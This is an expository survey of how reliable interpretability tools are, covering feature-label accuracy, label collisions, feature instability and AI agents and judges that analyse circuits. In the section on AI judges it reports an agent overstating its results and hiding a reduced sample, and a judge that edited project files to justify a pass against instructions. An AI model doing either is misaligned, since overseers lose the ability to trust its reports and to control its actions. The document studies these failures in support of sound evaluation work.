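Huang and colleagues tested 300 neuron labels with simulation scores of at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed words that fit each label and put them into sentences. The neurons were active on 64% of these words (the labels' precision). Only half of the words that activated a neuron fit its label (the label's recall). For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

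They then tested whether the model used these neurons as their labels implied. For example, while the model processed "The year after 2023 is", they set the chosen neurons to their values from "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons represented the year, the model should have answered "2001". On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as random ones, with number neurons the only exception. Neurons chosen because their activity matched the relevant words did far better, so useful neurons existed, but the labels mostly failed to identify them.

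These results come from testing an early explainer on neurons, so the error rates may not apply to current feature labels. The weaknesses of the scoring methods still apply, because they come from how the test passages are chosen.

### Features that stay silent

A label can describe a feature's known examples perfectly even if the feature doesn't activate on most similar texts. Tian, Tian and Hu measured this without using labels in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025). They gave 15 passages that activate a feature to GPT-4.1-mini and had it write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it.

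They tested 2,061 features from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B, and 1,347 of these had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of those 1,347, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) had 0.2 or less. Each feature was tested on only ten passages, so a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time. Some of the 82 may therefore have scored low by chance, but chance can't plausibly explain many of the 23.

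The new passages seem to have been fair tests. People looked at 62 passages that had failed to activate a feature and rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. The failure rate for the whole dictionary could be higher or lower than 6%, because Tian and colleagues excluded 79% of features at this dictionary size for being too rare or for depending on a longer context. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew.

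Feature absorption is one known cause of inaccurate labels. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra. The sparsity penalty is lower when one feature is active instead of two, so the algebra feature can learn to represent mathematics as well, and the mathematics feature then stays inactive on algebra. The label "mathematics" fits every passage on which that feature is active, but someone using the feature to find mathematical text would miss the algebra.

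Absorption is related to feature splitting, in which several features divide up one concept. Splitting is harmless if the parts make sense, such as algebra and geometry. But *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of features in Gemma 2 9B whose split doesn't make sense. One feature responds to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and the other only to "state". Each label looked right on its own, and an expert noticed the problem only by reading the two features' examples side by side.

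Ordinary scores also seem to miss splitting and absorption. *C²R* (2026) introduces a training method meant to reduce both, but its interpretability score stayed about the same. Poor scoring is unlikely to explain this, since the language model that did the scoring matched human judgments 97.3% of the time.

Features also miss content they detect in English when it is written in a less common language. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, picked features of Gemma 3 27B that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content. In a late layer, these features missed 7.3% of English paraphrases but 30.1% of Serbian translations. Serbian has two alphabets with an exact conversion between them, and the features missed 25.6% of sentences in Latin script and 34.6% of the same sentences in Cyrillic. One feature labelled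 "political leaders" was active on a sentence about Hu in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic.

The gap between English and Serbian is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Karne chose features that responded to the English and Russian versions. The gap between the two alphabets doesn't have this problem. The model may still recognise the same content in Serbian through another feature, but an auditor who watches only the labelled feature would miss it.

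### One label for many features

Even an accurate label may fit many features. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) studied 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that people had labelled by hand. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" alone was used for 101 features. On average, knowing only a feature's label leaves about as much uncertainty as choosing among seven equally likely features.

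In practice, knowing where a feature is in a model removes some of this ambiguity. The 101 "plural nouns" features come from 18 places in the two models, an average of about six per place. Many of the labelled Gemma features concern similar concepts, so the rate for a whole dictionary could be lower. On the other hand, McCann counts only exact matches, so "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) count as different labels. McCann expects machine-written labels to be worse but did not test any.

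This example, with made-up numbers, shows why detection misses the problem. Feature A responds to plural nouns in algebra and feature B to plural nouns in biology, but both have the label "plural nouns". To score A, a judge uses the label to guess which of 20 phrases activate it: ten algebra phrases that do and ten random phrases that don't. The judge gets all of them right except one random phrase, "old shoes", so A scores 19 out of 20, or 95%. B gets 95% in the same way. But given the phrase "two enzymes", a judge using the label would predict that both features are active, when only B is.

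McCann's proposed discrimination score tests a label on the features most easily confused with the one it describes:

S(A) = (1/k) Σ P[J(t⁺) > J(t⁻)], summed over k similar features

J(t) is the judge's probability that A is active on text t, given only A's label. For each similar feature, t⁺ is a text that activates A but not the other feature, and t⁻ is a text that does the reverse. In the example, B is the only similar feature, so k is 1. The table gives the judge's probabilities for four pairs, first with the original label and then with a more specific one.

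| t⁺ (activates A) | t⁻ (activates B) | "Plural nouns" | "Plural nouns in algebra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| two matrices | two enzymes | 0.95 and 0.96, wrong | 0.94 and 0.08, right |
| the polynomials | the proteins | 0.97 and 0.94, right | 0.97 and 0.05, right |
| these integers | these mammals | 0.93 and 0.95, wrong | 0.92 and 0.10, right |
| all triangles | all bacteria | 0.96 and 0.92, right | 0.85 and 0.06, right |

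The original label is right on two of the four pairs, a score of 0.5, the same as guessing. The specific label is right on all four. People who label features often know the missing detail. For example, notes on some of the real "plural nouns" features mention "algebra contexts" or "scientific contexts", but the label leaves this out.

McCann suggests a test that compares each feature with eight others, using four pairs of texts for each comparison. The test would take 64 judgments per feature, and McCann has not yet run it. A simpler proposal divides a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label, so a score of 0.95 would become 0.009 for each of the 101 features that share one label. A labelling program could avoid that penalty by changing a word in the label, so the adjusted score would be a poor target to optimise.

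### Which step fails

A label may be bad because the language model described the feature poorly or because the feature has no clear meaning. Kim and colleagues built DECODE, a visual tool, to tell these cases apart. Three experts used it to sort the 16,384 features in one dictionary for Gemma 2 9B. They first looked for pairs of features that split a concept arbitrarily, then judged whether three language models' labels fit each feature's examples, and finally looked for the cause of each failure. Each expert assigned final categories to between 85 and 106 features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest.

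| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels fit | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Feature has no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Labels miss a pattern in the wording | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Labels miss the topic or context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Arbitrary split between two features | 57 | 18 | 42 |

On these figures, 45–51% of features have good labels. Explainer errors account for only 5–9%, and most of the remaining features have no clear meaning, so a better explainer wouldn't help label them.

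These totals are rough, because the classifier was inaccurate. Kim and colleagues compared the experts' and the classifier's judgments with a reference set labelled by a language model and one of the researchers. The experts scored 0.60–0.65 and the classifier 0.23–0.29 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall and gives every category equal weight, although the reference set contained many difficult cases. Among the features that the experts categorised by hand, only 18–24% had no coherent pattern, compared with 43–46% of the whole dictionary. The tool didn't choose those features at random, so neither figure is a good estimate of the true rate.

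Automatic scores were much worse than the experts at finding meaningless features. A version that used only score thresholds found 10% of these features and classified 58% of them as having good labels. The experts and the classifier together found 67–87%.

### What activates a feature and what it does

Some features that look incoherent may have a clear effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. Anyone who looked only at those texts could easily call it noise. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such features may need a separate category.

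Detection scores don't measure what a neuron is used for. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The model could use it to prepare a capital letter or to count sentences, and the label "full stops" would get the same detection score in both cases.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) labels features by their effects on the model's output. It builds labels from the tokens that amplifying a feature makes more likely, or from the tokens that the feature's direction favours when passed straight to the model's output step. These labels captured effects better than labels based on texts that activate the feature. Combining both kinds of label gave the best results on tests of inputs and outputs.

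Intervention scoring checks labels that describe a feature's effect on a model's output. The model writes some text normally and some with the feature altered. The score measures how much more likely an evaluator language model finds the label after reading the altered text than after reading the normal text. Scores should be compared only between interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention can make the model repeat one word whatever the feature means, and that repetition is very easy to describe.

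The kind of label an auditor needs depends on what they want to claim. To monitor whether a model is reading about weapons, an auditor needs to know what activates a feature and how often the feature misses relevant text. To claim that a feature makes the model deceive users, or to suppress it for that reason, the auditor needs to know how the feature affects the output. Claims about a hidden goal usually require both, because the auditor has to say when the goal becomes active and what it makes the model do. Labels in public catalogues mostly describe activating texts, so they support claims about what a model is reading better than claims about what a feature makes it do.

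### What improves labels

The largest measured gains come from changing the features. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) used the same labelling pipeline to score sparse autoencoders and skip transcoders, which have an extra direct path for the linear part of an MLP's computation. Each pair of numbers in the table lists the autoencoder first and the skip transcoder second.

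| Model | Detection, % | Fuzzing, % | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, 32 active features | 70.2 → 80.9 | 74.6 → 86.4 | 0.28 → 0.47 |
| Pythia 160M, 64 active features | 67.2 → 81.1 | 71.8 → 86.9 | 0.30 → 0.42 |
| Pythia 410M | 72.7 → 83.8 | 78.4 → 89.5 | 0.35 → 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7 → 79.4 | 77.2 → 85.7 | 0.34 → 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8 → 79.6 | 80.5 → 84.6 | 0.35 → 0.44 |

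Detection scores rose by 4 to 14 percentage points, with the smallest gain in the largest model. Ordinary transcoders achieved most of the improvement where the comparison included them. But absorption was about as common as in autoencoders, so a higher score doesn't mean a feature covers everything its label describes. Labels can also score well on features that training did not produce, as Heap and colleagues found in random networks.

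Other methods test a label before accepting it. OpenAI raised scores in 2023 by having GPT-4 think of counterexamples and revise its labels. *SAGE* (2025) automates this by testing several candidate labels for each feature. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 closely matched texts that shouldn't, then revises the label to account for any failures. If two labels do equally well, it records that the feature has several meanings. Matched texts could expose the "2000 and 2001" error that random passages nearly always miss, if one of them contains "2001".

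## Can AI agents take over the explaining and the checking?

To explain a behaviour from a list of labelled features, someone has to group the related nodes in the graph, work out what each group does, test that explanation on the model and judge the result. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) cites an estimate from a panel discussion among circuit researchers that an experienced reader needs about two hours per graph. At that rate, 1,000 graphs would take one person about a year of full-time work. AI agents can now attempt each of these steps. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) argues that the bottleneck has moved from running the experiments to reviewing and trusting the agents that run them.

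### Grouping the nodes of a graph

The simplest approach is to ask a language model to group the features. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe each feature based on five texts that activate it and the words it promotes, then sort the descriptions into groups. This cost 3 to 6 cents for a graph of about 80 nodes. For 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the method found a group for the middle step (such as "Texas"). Suppressing these groups in Gemma 2 2B made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the known structure.

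They also compared automatic groups with human ones on 15 graphs. A language model judge read a group's description and had to pick the group's member from ten feature descriptions. It was right 81–83% of the time for automatic groups similar in size to the human ones, and 67% for the human groups. This doesn't show that the automatic groups are better, because they were built from descriptions written by a language model, and the judge saw only such descriptions. When the judge had to pick out real texts that activate the features, both kinds of group scored about 82%.

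*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures which input words drive each neuron in the graph and which next tokens the neuron promotes, then clusters neurons with similar profiles. A language model writes several descriptions of each cluster, and the program keeps the one with the best simulation score, calculated here for the profile instead of the activations. On the capitals task, the program's descriptions of output effects scored 0.81 on average, compared with 0.65 for human descriptions. For inputs, the two scored the same. The comparison probably favours the program, since it chose its descriptions by the same score.

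Birardi and Paulo's method, probe prompting, tests each feature on four or five new prompts about the same concepts. One feature in the Dallas graph seems to detect the word "is". On the new prompts, it responds to "is", "the" and "as", each time just before the word "capital", so the program labels it "Say (capital)". Fixed rules give every feature one of four roles, and features with the same role and name form a group. A researcher can therefore trace any assignment back to a rule. However, Birardi and Paulo tuned the rules on pilot graphs and didn't measure how much the results depend on them.

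They tested the groups by trying to swap one answer for another. To change "Indianapolis" to "Saint Paul", for example, they suppressed the features labelled for Indiana and amplified those for Minnesota. The table shows how often the target answer appeared. The random features matched the labelled ones in number and layer. The last column gives the results for the most influential features in the graph, whatever their labels.

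| Task | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of fictional characters | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First names of painters | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

This is good evidence that the labels carry information about what the features do, but weaker evidence about the model's intermediate steps. For each swap, the program could choose the best of seven combinations of city, state and capital features, and many of these combinations amplify features that promote the target answer directly. Such a swap could work even if the model never used the state as an intermediate step.

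Only the Dallas graph had human-made groups. When Birardi and Paulo tried to change the answers for 49 other states to "Austin", the automatic and human-made groups did about equally well, succeeding 40 and 38 times respectively.

### An agent that runs its own experiments

The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* has more freedom. It uses Claude Opus 4.1 and receives 20 prompts and a list of the components in a circuit that people have already found. It studies one component at a time. In each round, it reviews the latest results, proposes three to five hypotheses and requests new experiments. It can see where a head attends, patch activations, or see which words a component's output makes more likely, and it can write its own prompts for these tests. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls per component. At the end, Claude groups the components by function.

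The researchers compared the results with published analyses of six circuits. Two of the circuits perform IOI (one in GPT-2 Small, one in Pythia-160M) and one performs greater-than. The other three complete acronyms, recall an object's colour, and track which object is in which box. GPT-5 acted as judge, matching each of the agent's explanations to one of the experts' descriptions for that circuit. The agent got credit if the experts had given that description to the same component.

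The agent scored fairly well but rarely matched the experts completely. A simpler system, in which Claude answered from one fixed batch of results, did about as well.

The scoring was also lenient, since the judge had to choose one of the experts' descriptions even if none fitted well. Greater-than has only two descriptions, one for the heads and one for the MLPs, so a random choice would be right half the time. An explanation can also get details wrong and still be matched to the right description. For example, the agent concluded that one of the IOI name mover heads works only for human names in social situations. The hand analysis makes no such claim, but a judge would probably still match this explanation to the name movers.

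### Why agreement with experts is a poor test

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* identifies three problems with this kind of comparison. One is that the experts' answers can be incomplete or wrong. In Pythia-160M, the published analysis calls head 6 in layer 2 a "previous token" head, but on 150 ordinary texts the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. In the box-tracking circuit, the experts describe 40 heads as fetching the right object, but only 12 of them attended most strongly to that object on more than half of 500 examples. An agent that described the other 28 accurately could lose points for disagreeing with the experts.

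Scoring the final answer also ignores how the agent reached it. The agent got no credit for testing its ideas on sentences with companies instead of people, or with different verbs, even though the simpler system couldn't test anything.

The most serious problem is that the language model may be able to give the answer without doing the analysis. When the researchers asked about the IOI circuit, Claude listed the name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads with the correct layer and head numbers, without running any experiments. It had not mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, and most of its explanations didn't use the published terminology, so the problem would have been easy to miss. For the box-tracking task, Claude didn't recall the published circuit but guessed a broadly similar algorithm from the prompt alone.

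To test whether Claude was using the evidence, the researchers mixed the experimental results on IOI with randomly shuffled versions. Accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply, so Claude wasn't relying on memory alone. But the result at lower noise levels is hard to interpret. If a head puts 80% of its attention on "Mary", then with 60% noise "Mary" gets about 32% and some random word about 48%, so on a single prompt the head appears to attend most to the wrong word. Claude could have recovered the right word by comparing many prompts, or it could have remembered it.

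### Exchanging components

The same paper proposes a test that needs no expert answers. If two heads do the same job, replacing one head's weights with the other's should hardly change the model's output. The researchers do this separately for the weights that determine where a head attends and the weights that determine what it writes. They measure how much each swap changes the model's next-token probabilities, then average the two results to get the distance between the heads.

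A good grouping puts heads with small distances together. The silhouette score measures this for each head:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the head's average distance to the rest of its group, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.4, the score is 0.75. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the average scores. Those for the agent and the simpler system are also averaged over repeated runs.

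| Circuit | Random groups | Experts | Agent | Simpler system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems scored higher than random groups on every circuit but lower than the experts on most. The experts' scores are also low, so either their groups are loose or the test is noisy. Higher scores tended to go with closer agreement with the experts, except on IOI in Pythia, where the two were almost unrelated.

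The test checks the groups, not the explanations, so an agent that correctly grouped the name movers but described them as suppressing names would get the same score as one that described them correctly. Two heads that do little on the test prompts, such as backup heads, could seem interchangeable even if their jobs differ. Two heads with the same job might fail the test because they read their information from different directions in the residual stream.

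### Circuits with a built-in answer

Another way to avoid memorised answers is to use circuits that nobody has written about. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 of the small InterpBench models and left out IOI. The circuits in these models are known because people trained them in. The paper's agent, HyVE, observes a component, forms a hypothesis and tests it by intervening on the model. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries again, up to three times. It then assigns each of the 163 components one of five roles, describes what the component does, and infers the task of the whole circuit.

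| Language model | Correct role | Description quality (0 to 1) | Correct task | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The role scores make the agents look more capable than they are, because 72 of the components have the same role and an agent that always chose it would be right 44% of the time. The description scores are more informative, and even the best models earned less than 60% of the possible credit on them.

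The three stronger models nearly always formed hypotheses that fit their observations, but they made more mistakes when testing those hypotheses. For a circuit that detects spam words, one hypothesis was that an MLP combines information from earlier words, but the planned test didn't cover that part of the claim. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run, often because of mismatched array shapes or misused functions. Newer models will probably make fewer coding errors, but that won't help if the test doesn't check the claim.

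Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed steps. It identified the task as often as HyVE did with the same language model (77%). But it intervened on the model under study in only 15 cases. In another 12 it only observed the model, and in the other 4 it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. A score based on the final answer can't distinguish these cases from a real investigation.

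Results on the small models may not carry over to natural ones. Human raters checked descriptions of a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B, and judged eight of Claude's correct, six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini's. Gemini had the best description score on the small models, but here it often mistook signals that merely correlated with the answer for causes. One circuit is too little evidence to rank Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, but it shows that the benchmark ranking can reverse.

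### Training an agent to find circuits

All of these agents start from a circuit or graph that another method found. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained an agent to do the search itself by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a numerical reward. The agent starts with the 3,000 edges of GPT-2 Small that EAP-IG ranks highest for a behaviour and removes them in batches. Its reward is the change in

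Φ = w(1 − k/K) − λ max(0, τ − f)

where k of the K = 3,000 edges remain, f is the circuit's faithfulness and τ is a target. The constants w and λ set the weight of each part. Removing edges raises the reward until faithfulness falls below the target.

After training on variants of IOI, greater-than and Python documentation, the agent found circuits for seven new behaviours without further training. Khadka ran three checks for reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward without doing what its designer intended. The circuits contained 42 of the 44 components that people had identified for six of the behaviours. Removing a circuit reduced faithfulness to about zero, and random circuits of the same size also had a faithfulness of about zero.

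These checks make outright reward hacking less likely, but they are poor at detecting false positives. The circuits have 480 to 1,175 edges. If 600 edges were spread at random over the model's 156 components, each component would have about eight edges, so even a random circuit would contain nearly every named head. ACDC also found smaller circuits for nine of ten behaviours, such as 84 edges for greater-than compared with the agent's 464. The agent's circuits were usually somewhat more faithful, but many of their edges are probably unnecessary.

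The agent improves on the ranking it starts from. Between 30% and 50% of the edges it kept would not have been in an EAP-IG circuit of the same size, and deleting these edges lowered faithfulness on nine of ten behaviours. But the agent can't recover edges outside the initial 3,000 candidates. Khadka left out induction because a faithful circuit needed about 16,000 candidates.

### When an AI judge adds evidence

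A judge that reads only the explainer's report is unlikely to catch an error that isn't visible in the report. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built a judge that also reruns the code, and tested it on 30 interpretability projects by AI agents and people. It agreed with human reviewers more than 80% of the time, compared with about 45% for versions that couldn't run the code.

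In one project, an AI agent wrote that its result "strongly supports" the published IOI circuit, although its own circuit kept −4.2% of the behaviour. In another, the agent calculated its main score from only the first 20 examples and didn't say so. The human reviewer missed this, but the judge found it by repeating the calculation on all the data.

The judge found 67 of the 87 failures that people reported, plus 51 that they didn't. Some of the 51 may be false alarms, because a project counted as failing a check if the judge failed it in any of three runs. The judge also sometimes favoured passing a project. In early runs, it occasionally edited a project's files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to, so Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access.

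Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that together they provided only about two independent votes. A common formula for the effective number of votes is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges, two effective votes correspond to a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only about 2.3 votes. The figure could be different for judging circuits, which Kohli didn't test.

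Choosing a judge from a different developer than the explainer's helps somewhat, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors. But more accurate models also share more errors with each other, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge. In circuit analysis, the explainer and the judge may also have been trained on the same papers. GPT-5, the judge in the six-circuit comparison, recalled the IOI circuit from its training data and got the role of the S-inhibition heads partly wrong.

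An experiment whose outcome neither the explaining model nor the checking model controls is better evidence than a second model's opinion. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of unexpected model behaviour by having agents predict the effects of editing the prompt. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations predicted no better than agents that only read the transcript. A correct prediction is evidence for an explanation, but showing that the interpretability tools helped also requires comparing the agent with one that doesn't have them.

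## How do errors combine across stages and across models?

A claim about how a model works usually depends on several outputs of a pipeline at once. For example, someone might claim that a model reaches "Austin" by first working out that Dallas is in Texas. This relies on at least two labels ("Texas" and "say Austin") and two edges (from "Dallas" to "Texas" and from "Texas" to "say Austin"). Suppose each of the four is right with a probability of 0.8 and their errors are independent. The probability that all four are right is

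0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

The claim as a whole is probably wrong, even though each step is probably right. With eight steps, the probability that the whole claim is right would fall to 17%. These figures are illustrative, since real labels and edges have no single known error rate.

Testing the whole claim at once can make up for much of this. Suppose an intervention, such as swapping "Texas" for "California", produces the predicted answer 90% of the time when the claim is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong. Getting the predicted answer then raises the probability that the claim is right from 41% to 86%.

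### Errors with a shared cause

The labels and edges in a graph usually come from the same dictionary of features, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose a pipeline has four steps, and each is right 95% of the time on the half of prompts that the dictionary suits and 65% of the time on the other half. Each step is right 80% of the time on average, and all four are right about 50% of the time, compared with 41% if their errors were independent. If the steps always succeeded or failed together, the figure would be 80%.

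A shared dictionary can also lower the figure. If it has room for only one of two concepts that a claim needs, the step that depends on the other concept will be wrong. In the extreme case, no two of the four steps are wrong on the same claim, so each step's errors fall on a different 20% of the claims and only 20% are completely right. If each step is 80% accurate, the accuracy of the whole chain can therefore be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

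In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) measured errors in attribution graphs for TopK autoencoders, which keep the k highest-scoring features and set the rest to zero. A standard attribution graph assumes that the set of active features stays the same, but removing one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74–89% of cases. The graph's median error in predicting the next layer was 0.74–0.80, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is as bad as predicting no change. When Li also predicted which features would switch on or off, the error fell to 0.03–0.13.

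Chaining two of these improved predictions gave an error of 0.999, no better than predicting no change. Calculating through both layers at once, without converting the middle result into features, gave an error of 0.053. The conversion discards whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and that part turned out to be essential for an accurate prediction. The accuracy of each step was not enough to predict the chain's error.

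The improved predictions also did worse when Li used them to estimate the model's output on subject-verb agreement. Their average error was 0.285 logits, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. Features that switch on or off produce too large a change when converted back into activations, and in the real model the unreconstructed part of the activations cancels the excess. The standard graph leaves out both the switching and the unreconstructed part, so the two omissions partly cancel. This is one task in a model with 70 million parameters, but it shows that fixing one stage can make the final result worse.

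Some uses can tolerate errors in individual steps. *CircuitSteer* (2026) ran a circuit search in Gemma 2 2B on two random draws of examples. It then used each circuit to build steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. For sycophancy, the circuits' edges had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.58, but the vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97. Each vector is an average over many features, so a few different edges hardly change it. Someone who wants to reduce sycophancy can therefore accept wrong edges that would make an explanation of it wrong.

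### Searching for rare features

Errors combine differently when someone screens a whole catalogue of features. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 of 100,000 features are concerning, and that a test catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The test would find 16 concerning features and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 1.6% of the flagged features would be concerning.

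A second test with the same error rates, and errors independent of the first test's, would keep about 13 of the 16 concerning features and only 10 of the 1,000 false positives. More than half of the remaining list would be correct, but the two tests together would have missed about seven of the 20 concerning features.

This improvement depends almost entirely on independence. If each test flags a feature with probability p, and their results have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both flag it is

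p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is 0.8 for concerning features and 0.01 for harmless ones. The table assumes the same correlation for both kinds.

| Correlation | Concerning features kept | Harmless features kept | Share of the list that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 10 | 56% |
| 0.01 | 13 | 20 | 39% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 109 | 11% |
| 0.44 | 14 | 446 | 3% |
| 1 | 16 | 1,000 | 1.6% |

A correlation of 0.01 between tests doubles the false alarms, because independent tests would almost never flag the same harmless feature. A correlation of 0.44 removes most of the benefit of combining tests. Kohli's nine language-model judges showed about that much correlation on a different task.

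If a feature responds to crime novels but is labeled "planning to deceive", two language models that read only the label could both wrongly flag it. Suppressing the feature and checking how the behavior of the model being studied changes is a more independent test, though it still relies on the same feature dictionary.

Search algorithms can also produce similar results for reasons unrelated to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared circuits of heads and MLPs in five models. EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. Ablating another task's EAP-IG circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as ablating the task's own (a difference of 0.7 percentage points). Some of the shared components are probably MLPs that every task needs, so they aren't necessarily errors, but finding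 them again with EAP-IG is little evidence that they explain a particular task.

### Reporting the clearest graph

Papers on attribution graphs usually show a few clear examples, which is reasonable as long as readers don't take them as typical. If a method gives a satisfying graph for only 5% of prompts, someone who tries 50 prompts still has a 92% chance of getting at least one satisfying graph. A reader who sees only that graph can't tell this method from one that works on most prompts.

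The best example also tends to look better than it is, because its high score is partly luck. If clarity scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 20 is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. If half of the variance in scores is noise, a new measurement of the same graph would on average be only half as far above the mean.

Lindsey and colleagues reduced this problem by also estimating how often their graphs gave satisfying insight. Choosing the prompts and the measure of success in advance is a stronger safeguard. Li did this for the main experiments and marked the analyses added later.

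### Training the dictionary again

Chance also affects which features an autoencoder learns, because training starts from random numbers set by a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained an autoencoder with about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of those features also appeared when they used another seed.

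Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs), and 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%).

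Many unstable features respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% for stable features. Removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features.

The unstable features together cover much the same subspace (a region of the activation space) in every run, so they are not just noise. For example, in three dimensions, one run might learn the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another might learn (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. Both sets cover the whole space, but the highest cosine similarity between a direction in one and a direction in the other is 2/3, so no feature counts as reappearing.

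Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data. They planted 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. The ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, however, the unstable features spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, so two runs would overlap considerably by chance. The measured overlap exceeded chance, but it doesn't identify a small set of concepts that an auditor could use instead of the features, or show that every unstable feature arises this way.

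Retraining with a different seed can reveal errors that label scores miss. In a GPT-2 with random weights, hardly any features were stable across runs, although their labels could still score highly. But a feature can also reappear because the same error occurs in every run. If the sparsity penalty favours a mathematics feature that doesn't activate on algebra, it will probably favour that feature whatever the seed.

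Larger dictionaries don't solve the problem of features changing between runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that about 9,800 of a transcoder's 32,000 features reappeared in a second run, and only a little over twice as many did in their million-feature version. The type of autoencoder matters more. In GPT-2, the older ReLU design had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the activations less accurately than TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues also built more stable dictionaries by pooling features from several runs, with almost no loss of accuracy.

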